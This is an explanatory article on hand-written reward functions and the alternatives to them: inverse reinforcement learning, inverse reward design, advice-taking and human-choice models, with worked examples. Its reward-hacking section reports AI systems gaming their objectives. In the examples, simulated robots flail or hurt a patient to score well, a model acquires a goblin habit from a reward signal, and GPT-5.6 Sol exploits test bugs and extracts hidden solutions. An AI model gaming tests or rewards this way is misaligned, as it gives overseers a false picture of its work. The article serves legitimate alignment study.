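# Inverse reinforcement learning, inverse reward design and advice-taking as alternatives to hand-written reward functions

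## What a reward function does and why writing one by hand goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train simulated robots, game players, driving software and, more recently, the large language models behind chatbots. Each time, somebody has to supply the reward function, and textbooks offer little guidance on how to write one. Sutton and Barto's standard introduction gives the problem four paragraphs, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues noted in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021).

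Designers usually write a reward function by hand, listing what matters in the task and assigning numbers to it. The result is a proxy reward. It may differ from the true objective, which is the reward function that would express what the designer wants, whether or not they can write it down. Researchers have developed several ways to rely less on the hand-written function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, usually a person's demonstrations of the task. Inverse reward design (IRD) keeps the hand-written reward but treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted. Advice-taking systems use information that a person gives without doing the task, such as a rule or a hint. All three compete with a method now central to training language models, in which people judge which of two behaviours is better.

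### States, actions and totals

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Some versions add a fixed number of steps or a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

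A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is one sequence of states and actions from start to end. The trajectory's return is the sum of the rewards along it. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the random outcomes that could occur.

Most hand-written rewards are linear. The designer picks some features, which are measured properties of behaviour such as the number of grass cells crossed, and gives each a weight. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write the reward of a trajectory ξ as

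r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

where φ(ξ) is the list of feature counts and w the list of weights. Writing a reward then comes down to two decisions: which features to count, and how much of one is worth giving up for another.

The second decision also sets how much risk is acceptable, because the agent maximizes expected return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car for which a safe trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats parking. Driving scores better than parking until the car crashes on one trip in six. An engineer who chose −50 because it looked severe has accepted any crash rate below that, probably without working it out.

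### A delivery robot and a field with lava

An example adapted from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how a reward function can pass every test and still fail. A delivery robot has to cross a field to a drop-off point. The true reward function has three features, with weights of −1 for each move, −2 for each grass cell crossed and −10 for each lava cell crossed. The designer tests the robot on a training field of dirt and grass, but the robot later works on a field of dirt and lava. The designer never thought of lava, and so gives it a weight of 0.

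| Field | Route | Moves | Grass cells | Lava cells | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Dirt | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Training | Grass | 5 | 3 | 0 | −11 | −11 |
| Deployment | Dirt | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Deployment | Lava | 4 | 0 | 2 | −24 | −4 |

On the training field, the proxy and the true objective give identical scores, so the robot correctly takes the dirt route and more testing there would not reveal a fault. On the deployment field, the proxy gives the lava route −4 and the dirt route −8, so the robot drives through the lava, which scores −24 under the true objective. The learning algorithm is working correctly, and a better one would take the lava route more reliably because the error is in the proxy.

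Leaving a feature out therefore gives it a weight of 0, which here means the robot loses no points for crossing lava. The designer did not need the exact weight, though. The lava route scores −4 + 2w when lava has weight w, and this falls below −8 for any w under −2, so −3 would have kept this robot on the dirt just as well as −10. The same tolerance hides errors on the training field, where any grass weight below −1 produces the dirt route. Seeing the robot take that route shows only that the grass weight is below −1 and gives no information about the lava weight.

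In the original version, the designer has no chance to write the 0, because the robot recognises terrain with a classifier that was never trained on lava. The classifier's output on lava is meaningless, so the reward computed from it is arbitrary.

### How engineers write rewards

Designers commonly work by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what it does, change the numbers and start again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and corresponded with authors about their methods. All eight groups that described how they had arrived at their reward had written a linear function and then adjusted its weights or features until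 the car drove acceptably.

The most faithful reward for many tasks is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but an agent that starts out acting at random may almost never succeed and so has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add hints, in the form of extra rewards or penalties meant to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers did this, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Such hints reflect somebody's idea of what good driving looks like, and they can discourage good driving in some situations. A penalty on lane changes, for instance, also discourages moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues examined eight of those 13 papers more closely, as part of a set of ten, and found that none of the eight separated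 the hints from the reward that was supposed to define the task.

A simple way to check a finished reward function is to score two trajectories whose order nobody would dispute. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well and crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers they examined closely gave enough detail for the calculation, and in seven of them the crash earned the higher return. The other two ranked the trajectories correctly but failed on risk, according to the same kind of break-even calculation as in the parked-car example. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers concerned a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't matter, but a factor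 of 2,000 is large enough to allow for both.

One argument for lenient crash penalties is that if the penalty is too large, an agent that still drives badly will correctly learn that its best option is never to move, and will then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that this is a training problem and should be solved in training, by starting from a better policy or by gradually raising the penalty to its true value. That seems right, because a reward that misstates the task to help the agent learn can no longer be used to judge the result.

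To see where designers go wrong, which these papers do not show, Booth and colleagues watched 30 people write reward functions. Most were doctoral students, and all had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent in a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and thirst returned at random. Its score was the number of time steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. Each reward function consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

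Of the 30, 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy under that reward was not the best policy for keeping the agent fed. Most of these rewards still worked some of the time. Of all the submissions, 83% worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, and 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. The delivery robot's reward had the same problem, but this world had no lava and nothing was left out.

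The transcripts suggest a cause. Most participants (83%) at some point set their numbers by asking how good it was to be in each state, and only 30% remarked on how rewards would add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty and −1 for hungry and thirsty. This ranking seems sensible, but an agent maximizing these rewards does best by standing at the water and drinking forever, because each step there earns 0.3 while a long walk to the food risks thirst at −1 a step.

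Nearly everyone (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could have learned from the plain score. Trial and error also tied the rewards to the algorithm used to test them. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and settled on one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did markedly better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. Separately, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for this task by how well agents trained on them performed, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A reward may therefore work only with the settings under which its author tuned it.

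This is one toy problem, and an hour is a short time. But the conditions favoured the participants, who knew exactly how the agent would be scored and could have used that score as the reward, which designers of driving software cannot do.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with a harder task. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must touch down on a pad. They could see how their weights scored pairs of recorded flights and which flight in each pair an expert had preferred, but they did not see agents trained on their rewards. The five who had only this information adjusted their weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards reached the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a running score for how well their weights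 agreed with the expert's choices. They made about 44 adjustments on average, and their agents reached the pad in 63% of attempts. With groups this small, the size of the gain is very uncertain. The evidence that the task took effort is stronger, because both groups made dozens of revisions to eight numbers.

Language models now do much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model proposes reward code, trains policies on it, receives feedback and revises the code. These rewards typically outperform hand-written ones, but most are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. Someone still has to define better performance, and many of these systems use another hand-written reward to do so.

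### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy reward in a way that defeats the true objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases like a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects dust to collect it again. They class the drive through lava as a "negative side effect" of something the designer left out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines hacking more broadly, as any case where optimization moves behaviour towards a higher proxy score and a lower true one, which includes the drive through lava.

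The best-known early case is a boat in a racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. A more recent one comes from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots in which hand-written rewards define success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports on 67 policies trained for tasks that included walking and crawling. Nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, but they flailed their way forward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The only raters were two of the paper's authors. To check whether training had caused the odd movements, the researchers also scripted two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable score, so the fault lay in the reward rather than the training. In another simulation, of a robot caring for a patient, a policy for scratching an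 itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Reward hacking can also give language models odd verbal habits. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models began to put goblins and gremlins into their answers, and mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The signal was meant to reward the right style, but it also scored answers with creature metaphors higher. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. The habit spread beyond that personality because outputs from the affected models went into the training of new ones, as Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. According to OpenAI's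 *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and goblins became more frequent again.

Models can also exploit the tests of computer code that people write as a stand-in for working software. METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more than any publicly available model it had tested before, exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how the cheating was counted. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. Rogero cites two comparisons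 in which they generally do, each with one family of models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite.

Learning a reward function instead of writing it by hand does not remove the problem. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on human judgements reduces many considerations to one number, and that an automatic checker that looks only at final answers gives a sound proof and a fabricated one the same score. A reward inferred from demonstrations or advice is also a proxy, and its errors depend on what the person was able to show or say.

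## Choosing what to ask people for, given what they know

A person who cannot write a good reward function may still be able to do the task, describe part of it or recognise when someone else has done it well. A bus passenger can tell a smooth ride from a rough one without knowing how to drive, and a good driver may not know how many seconds of delay a gentler stop is worth. What to ask for depends on which of these abilities the person has.

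Demonstrations require the most skill. The person must do the task well, or nearly so, because the learning algorithm treats what they did as close to the best they could have done. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) add in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a learner has difficulty outperforming its demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

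A reward designer must find numbers that produce good behaviour, but does not have to do the task. If engineers use the reward directly, it must work everywhere the agent goes. Inverse reward design requires only that the reward work in the settings the designer had in mind, so the delivery robot's designer could forget about lava and still supply a reward the method can use.

An adviser needs to know only part of the task. Somebody who knows that the grass is newly sown can tell the robot to keep off it without knowing where the drop-off point is. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a definition of advice that also covers preference comparisons, but researchers usually treat the two separately. The judge in a comparison only has to recognise the better of two behaviours, without having to come up with one. This can still be hard if the two start from different situations, or if one of them looks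 better than it is.

| Input | What the person must be able to do | Main cost | What it cannot convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Do the task well, or nearly so | Skill and time for every demonstration | Behaviour beyond the person's ability; the weight of anything absent from the setting |
| Written reward | Choose features and weights that work in the settings they have in mind | Repeated rounds of training and adjustment | Anything the designer did not think of |
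| Advice | Know something true and useful about the task | Little for the adviser, but engineers must link the words to behaviour | Usually, the exact trade-off between features |
| Preference comparison | Recognise the better of two behaviours | Little per answer, but many answers | From one answer, how much better or why; anything on which the two do not differ |

### A common model of the person's choice

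To learn from any of these inputs, an algorithm needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's objective relates to what they do, say or choose. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed one that covers all four. In this model, a person chooses each input over others they could have given, and that choice is evidence of what they want.

The model has three parts. The choice set C contains everything the person could have done or said. The grounding ψ maps each option to robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence. Finally, the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

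P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The left side is the probability that a person with objective r chooses option c. Summing over every option c′ in the choice set makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best one. If an option maps to several possible trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

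| Input | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | The trajectory itself |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer could have written | What a robot trained on that reward does in the setting the designer had in mind |
| Language | Every instruction the person could have given | All trajectories that fit the instruction, each equally likely |
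| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The chosen trajectory |

In the delivery robot's training field, the dirt route scores −8 under the true objective and the grass route −11. If these are the only two routes, a person with β = 1 picks dirt with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. At β = 0.2, the 3-point gap is scaled down to 0.6, and the probability falls to 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁶), or about 0.65. With only two routes, it makes no difference whether the person drives one or picks one of two recordings, because the choice set is the same. A real demonstrator has far more routes to choose from, so one demonstration usually rules out more objectives than one comparison does.

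For language, suppose the person can say either "keep off the grass" or "take any route". The first instruction leaves only the dirt route, at −8. The second allows both routes, for an average of −9.5. At β = 1, the person gives the first instruction with probability 0.82. Comparing instructions this way also lets a robot consider what the person did not say. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so.

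Suppose the designer of a proxy reward is deciding between grass weights of −2 and −10. Both produce the dirt route on the training field, so the model gives them equal probability. A robot using this model rightly learns nothing from the designer's choice between them.

The robot then infers the objective from the choice. It starts with a probability for each candidate objective, multiplies each one by the probability that a person with that objective would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results to add up to 1. These updated probabilities are the posterior. For example, suppose the robot starts with two equally likely candidates. In the first, each grass cell subtracts 2 points. In the second, grass subtracts nothing and the grass route scores −5. If the person takes the dirt route once, the first candidate's probability rises to 95% at β = 1 but only to 65% at β = 0.2.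 At β = 0.2, it takes five dirt choices in a row to reach 95%.

The robot can update the same posterior with different kinds of input, such as a demonstration, an instruction and a comparison, by multiplying in the likelihood of each, as long as each input depends only on the objective and not on the others. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same scheme of choice sets and groundings for six kinds of feedback.

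The choice set, meaning the options the person chose from, is the weak point. In a comparison the options are on the screen, but for a demonstration the engineer has to guess what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) shows that a wrong guess can at worst lead a robot towards the opposite of the true objective.

### Where beta comes from

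Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula from the idea that people settle for "good enough". Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice would produce that shortfall, and the Boltzmann pattern is the one with the highest entropy, which means that using it adds no other assumptions about the person. Each shortfall corresponds to one value of β. On the training field, a person with β = 1 loses 0.14 points per choice on average, a person with β = 0.2 loses 1.06, and a person who chooses by tossing a coin loses 1.5.

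Because β multiplies the reward, doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A value of β is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, so an engineer cannot reuse it for a task that measures reward in different units.

The value of β also should not carry over from one kind of input to another. Guiding a robot arm through a task may be much harder than saying which of two recordings looks better, and people will make more mistakes at the harder task. Yet Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier systems typically used one fixed value for every kind of input, often 1. They instead measured β by giving people a known reward function, asking for demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop the robot, and choosing the β that made the responses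 most probable. They used four known reward functions and collected five responses to each. If each of those 20 responses were a choice between two routes whose rewards differed by 3 points, 19 correct answers would give a β of about 1, and 13 would give about 0.2.

Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person whose real β is 0.2 mistakenly takes the grass route. A robot that assumes 0.2 gives 65% probability to the candidate in which grass carries no penalty, and a few more choices will probably correct it. A robot that assumes 1 gives that candidate 95% after the same single mistake. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the person never makes mistakes, the true objective remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever β the robot assumes, so a low value only leaves the robot less certain than it could be. They recommend guessing low when there is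 no good estimate.

Measuring β is difficult because the person must act on somebody else's reward function as if it were their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the procedure for simplicity rather than practicality. Still, a fitted β improved the inferred rewards in their simulations, even when the simulated people had systematic biases instead of random errors, and it also helped in a study with real people. The value of β also affects what to ask for. In their simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β and less informative at high β.

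### Whether people know their own objective

The formula contains a fixed objective r that guides every choice. Applying it to a real person means assuming up to three things: that the person has a settled objective, that they know it well enough to act on it, and that they can state it. Demonstrations and comparisons depend on the first two assumptions. A written reward depends on all three, at least for the settings the designer had in mind, and advice depends on the third only for the part of the task it covers.

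*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function. The human does not have to state it, and the robot has to work it out from what the human does. Because the robot aims to increase the human's reward, a robot that sees somebody make coffee every morning learns to bring them coffee rather than to get coffee for itself.

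A person who knows the objective can still teach it badly by performing the task as well as possible, as one of the paper's examples shows. A human makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Their best output is two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot treats this as an expert demonstration, it concludes that the human prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

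To give that demonstration, the human has to know both what they want and how the robot learns. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, points out that for complicated robot tasks it may be easier for people to just do the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that teaching demonstrations beat expert ones in a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, but they used an algorithm in place of the human.

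For years, researchers could solve these games only when the robot had a handful of possible goals to consider. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the assumption that the human knows everything relevant, including the objective. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the video game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without being told what it should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The assistant uses a neural network to predict both the finished house and the player's next actions, then searches for the most useful sequence of moves.

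Real players placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the assistant than when they built alone, and they rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper scored 1.7, and an expert human helper scored 4.0. Players were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed similar ones.

This is good evidence that a machine can discover a detailed goal from somebody's behaviour. But the experimenters supplied the goal by showing each player the finished house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, so the experiment doesn't show that people have such detailed goals of their own. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with a written task description or a set of software tests as the hidden goal. Somebody would again have to decide the objective in advance and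 put it into words or code.

The project also tested the Boltzmann model against recordings of five people building houses. After five minutes, a simulated builder that was approximately Boltzmann-rational had finished 96% of the house, while the people had finished 42%. It also predicted their individual actions far less accurately than a model trained to imitate them. The most useful human models combined imitation with planning towards the goal. The Boltzmann formula may describe a single choice between two routes reasonably well, but it described the long series of small actions here poorly.

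People can also know an objective without being able to state it. The participants who wrote faulty rewards for Booth and colleagues knew exactly how the agent would be scored. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call this problem specification uncertainty. They assume that a designer could, given enough time, write a program that expresses their preferences, but does not know at the start which program that would be. This differs from ordinary uncertainty about the world because the designer could resolve it by working on the specification, without collecting new facts.

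The definition changes what the starting probabilities in the robot's calculation represent. They usually represent the robot's initial uncertainty about the objective, but the designer chooses them, so they may be wrong like any other part of the system. Marklund and colleagues therefore evaluate an agent against the designer's uncertainty instead. That seems better for a safety assessment, since otherwise an agent could look safe simply because its designer gave it convenient starting assumptions.

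People still have to specify what they want, whatever kind of input they are asked for. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a proxy reward cannot contain more information about the true objective than the person supplied, whether as code or as choices. One comparison between two options provides at most one bit, so if all 10⁴⁰⁰ Minecraft goals were equally likely, identifying one would take at least 1,329 comparisons. Real houses are more predictable, and the assistant could help as much as it did because it had learned from other houses where walls and roofs usually go.

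The claim that people have a settled objective and know it fails most obviously when they are still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this case by adapting a standard problem in which somebody repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs they do not know. In each round of the adapted version, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which option to carry out, and the person experiences the result. The robot sees the suggestions but never the results. The paper's everyday example is a robot helping somebody try out different ways to organise a desk.

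Suppose the usual arrangement is worth 0.5 a day, while a new one is worth 1 on four days out of five and 0 on the fifth, for an average of 0.8. Somebody who first tries the new arrangement on a bad day, and who always goes with whatever has worked best so far, will return to the old one and stay there. A robot that treats their choices as noisy but well informed sees one day of the new arrangement followed by months of the old one, and becomes increasingly confident that the old one is better. Random mistakes would average out, but this one persists because the person never tries the new arrangement again. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot which always carries out the person's most frequent choice can get permanently stuck this way. If the person knows what they want and picks it most often, the same robot makes only a limited number of mistakes.

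A robot can do better by taking into account that the person is learning. In the paper's simulations, the best policies first tried options on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, and only then settled on an option. Good learners were not always the easiest people to help. Someone who repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one does poorly alone, but the robot can infer exactly how the last round went from their next suggestion. When each result is simply good or bad, this lets the robot match the best possible learner. As in the paperclip example, informative behaviour helps the robot more than good performance does.

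Even this model assumes that each desk arrangement has a fixed average value for the person, who doesn't know it yet. Chan and colleagues note that preferences also change with experience. If using a standing desk changes what somebody wants from a desk, their choices before and after reflect different objectives, so there is no single r to infer.

An engineer can check for some of this by asking a person the same question early and late in a session. The answers tend to drift if the person is learning, whereas random errors scatter around a stable answer. Stable answers are weaker evidence, because the person who gave up on the new desk arrangement after one bad day also answers consistently. The robot would discover their mistake only by getting them to try the arrangement again.

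## Inferring a reward from demonstrations, step by step

To infer a reward from demonstrations, an engineer records people doing the task, chooses features and a model of human behavior, fits a reward to the recordings, and trains a policy on that reward. Most of the research concerns the fitting step, but the earlier choices limit which rewards any fitting algorithm can find.

### From recordings to a policy

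The recordings can come from people who were doing the task anyway. This takes little extra effort, but nobody has recorded what each person was trying to do. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had to guess from GPS data where each taxi trip ended, and they discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. Demonstrations made on request take more effort but let the engineer select the best ones. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, had a pilot fly each manoeuvre about ten times and typically used the best five.

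The engineer also needs a map, a simulator or a safe way to experiment, because the algorithm has to compare what the person did with what they could have done. For taxis, the road map is enough. A helicopter team has to estimate from flight data how the machine responds to its controls.

A short list of features needs few demonstrations and produces weights that an engineer can read. But the algorithm will explain all behaviour by the features on the list, even when the person cared about something else. At the other extreme, a separate feature for every location can express any reward on one map, but the weights are useless on another map. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) found that their algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they specified which of 64 features mattered. Engineers who know the task well should therefore use that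 knowledge to choose the features.

The simplest human model assumes that the person acts optimally. It needs no rationality parameter, but a single mistake can rule out the true objective. The Boltzmann model from the previous section allows for mistakes, but the engineer must set β and decide whether to apply the model to single actions or whole trajectories. That decision affects which reward is inferred.

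Fitting can produce one best reward or a posterior distribution over many rewards. A single reward is quicker to compute and easier to use, while a posterior shows which weights the demonstrations leave uncertain. Either way, the algorithm usually has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each reward it considers. The last step, training a policy on the finished reward, is ordinary reinforcement learning.

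### When plain imitation is enough

An engineer can also copy the behaviour without inferring a reward. In behavioural cloning, a program learns to predict the action the person took in each recorded state. This needs no simulator, features or reinforcement learning.

Small errors accumulate in behavioral cloning. A cloned policy that errs on one step in a hundred has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. An error can take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to err again. Ho and Ermon (2016) explain in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that cloning therefore tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. IRL avoids the problem by scoring whole trajectories, so training on the inferred reward favors policies that get back on course after an error.

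Abbeel and Ng compared IRL with three imitation methods on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions of which only a few carried a reward. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. The first imitation method repeated the demonstrator's action wherever it had seen one and otherwise moved at random. The other two learned a single rule for each region. The IRL algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations. The first imitation method needed far more, and the other two never reached that level because a single rule per region was too crude. The test suited IRL because the true reward was a weighted sum of the features that the algorithm received.

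Plain imitation is enough when demonstrations are plentiful and cover the situations the agent will meet, when its body and surroundings match the demonstrator's, and when it doesn't need to do better than the demonstrator. A delivery robot that crosses the same field every day can copy the dirt route.

If a fallen tree blocks that route, the copied policy offers no guidance, but a reward function still ranks the remaining routes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the more general point that an inferred reward remains a useful starting point when the new problem differs mildly from the old one, such as by having some extra states. Toussaint's lecture *Inverse RL* (2024) adds that an agent with the reward may outperform the demonstrator. Both advantages depend on inferring roughly the right reward, and the early algorithms differ mainly in how they try to ensure that.

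### Ng and Russell's linear program

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. They began by working out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Suppose the person takes action 1 in every state, which is only a matter of labelling. The policy is optimal if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

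Here R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of next-state probabilities under the person's action and the alternative. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the total future reward from each state if the person keeps choosing the demonstrated action. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the person's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

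A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell needed some way to choose among the rewards that pass, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes their two criteria. The reward should make the person's action beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and it should be small, ideally zero in most states. Together they give the objective

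maximize Σₛ minₐ [(P₁(s) − Pₐ(s))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and to an upper limit on the size of each reward. P₁(s) and Pₐ(s) are the rows of the two tables for state s. The number λ, which the engineer sets, controls how strongly the algorithm prefers small rewards. Everything in the problem is linear in R, so a standard method called linear programming solves it efficiently.

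We can try the same criteria on the delivery robot's training field, where the dirt route takes 8 moves and the grass route takes 5 moves and crosses 3 grass cells. With the move weight fixed at −1 and the grass weight limited to between −10 and 10, the optimality condition allows any grass weight from −10 to −1 after one demonstration of the dirt route. Lowering the grass weight by 1 within this range widens the dirt route's lead by 3 but adds λ to the penalty. If the engineer sets λ below 3, the answer is −10. If λ is above 3, the answer is −1, where the two routes tie. No value of λ singles out the true weight of −2.

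Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms need the person's complete policy, including what they would do in states they never visited. The third works from sampled trajectories. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, compares the person's behavior with a growing set of computer-generated policies, and adjusts the weights to increase the margin by which the person's behavior scores higher. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe it as an important first step but not very practical.

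### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng kept that loop but no longer tried to find the true reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same average total for every feature earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. An agent can therefore perform as well as the demonstrator by matching the demonstrator's average feature totals, without knowing the demonstrator's weights.

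Write μ_E for the demonstrator's average feature totals and μⱼ for those of the j-th policy found so far. In each round, the algorithm looks for the weights w under which the demonstrator beats all of these policies by the widest margin t:

maximize t, subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μⱼ + t for every j, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

The last condition limits the overall size of the weights, since otherwise doubling them would double the margin. The algorithm then trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the set and repeats. It stops when t falls to a small number ε chosen in advance, because no weights of the permitted size can then separate the demonstrator from every policy in the set by more than ε. The engineer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the robot can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average totals within ε of the demonstrator's.

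On the training field, the demonstrated totals are 8 moves and 0 grass cells. Suppose the algorithm starts with the grass route, which takes 5 moves and crosses 3 grass cells. The weights that best separate the two routes are 0.71 for each move and −0.71 for each grass cell. Under these weights, the dirt route scores 5.7 and the grass route 1.4, so the new policy takes the dirt route. Its totals match the demonstration, and the algorithm stops. The robot behaves correctly, but the inferred reward is positive for every move. On a field with two dirt routes, of 8 and 12 moves, the same reward would make the robot take the 12-move route. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers the policy and not the weights, so it doesn't apply when the weights are reused elsewhere.

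Abbeel and Ng also prove that the loop always finishes, and they bound the number of demonstrations it needs. The bound is very conservative. For the 64-feature grid, it is about 100,000 demonstrations to come within 10% of the highest possible total with 95% confidence, though a few were enough to get close in the experiment. If no weighted sum of the features equals the true reward exactly, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest gap in any state between the true reward and the closest weighted sum. This guarantee is useful when the feature list is nearly right, but it helps little when the list omits something like lava, because the gap can then be large.

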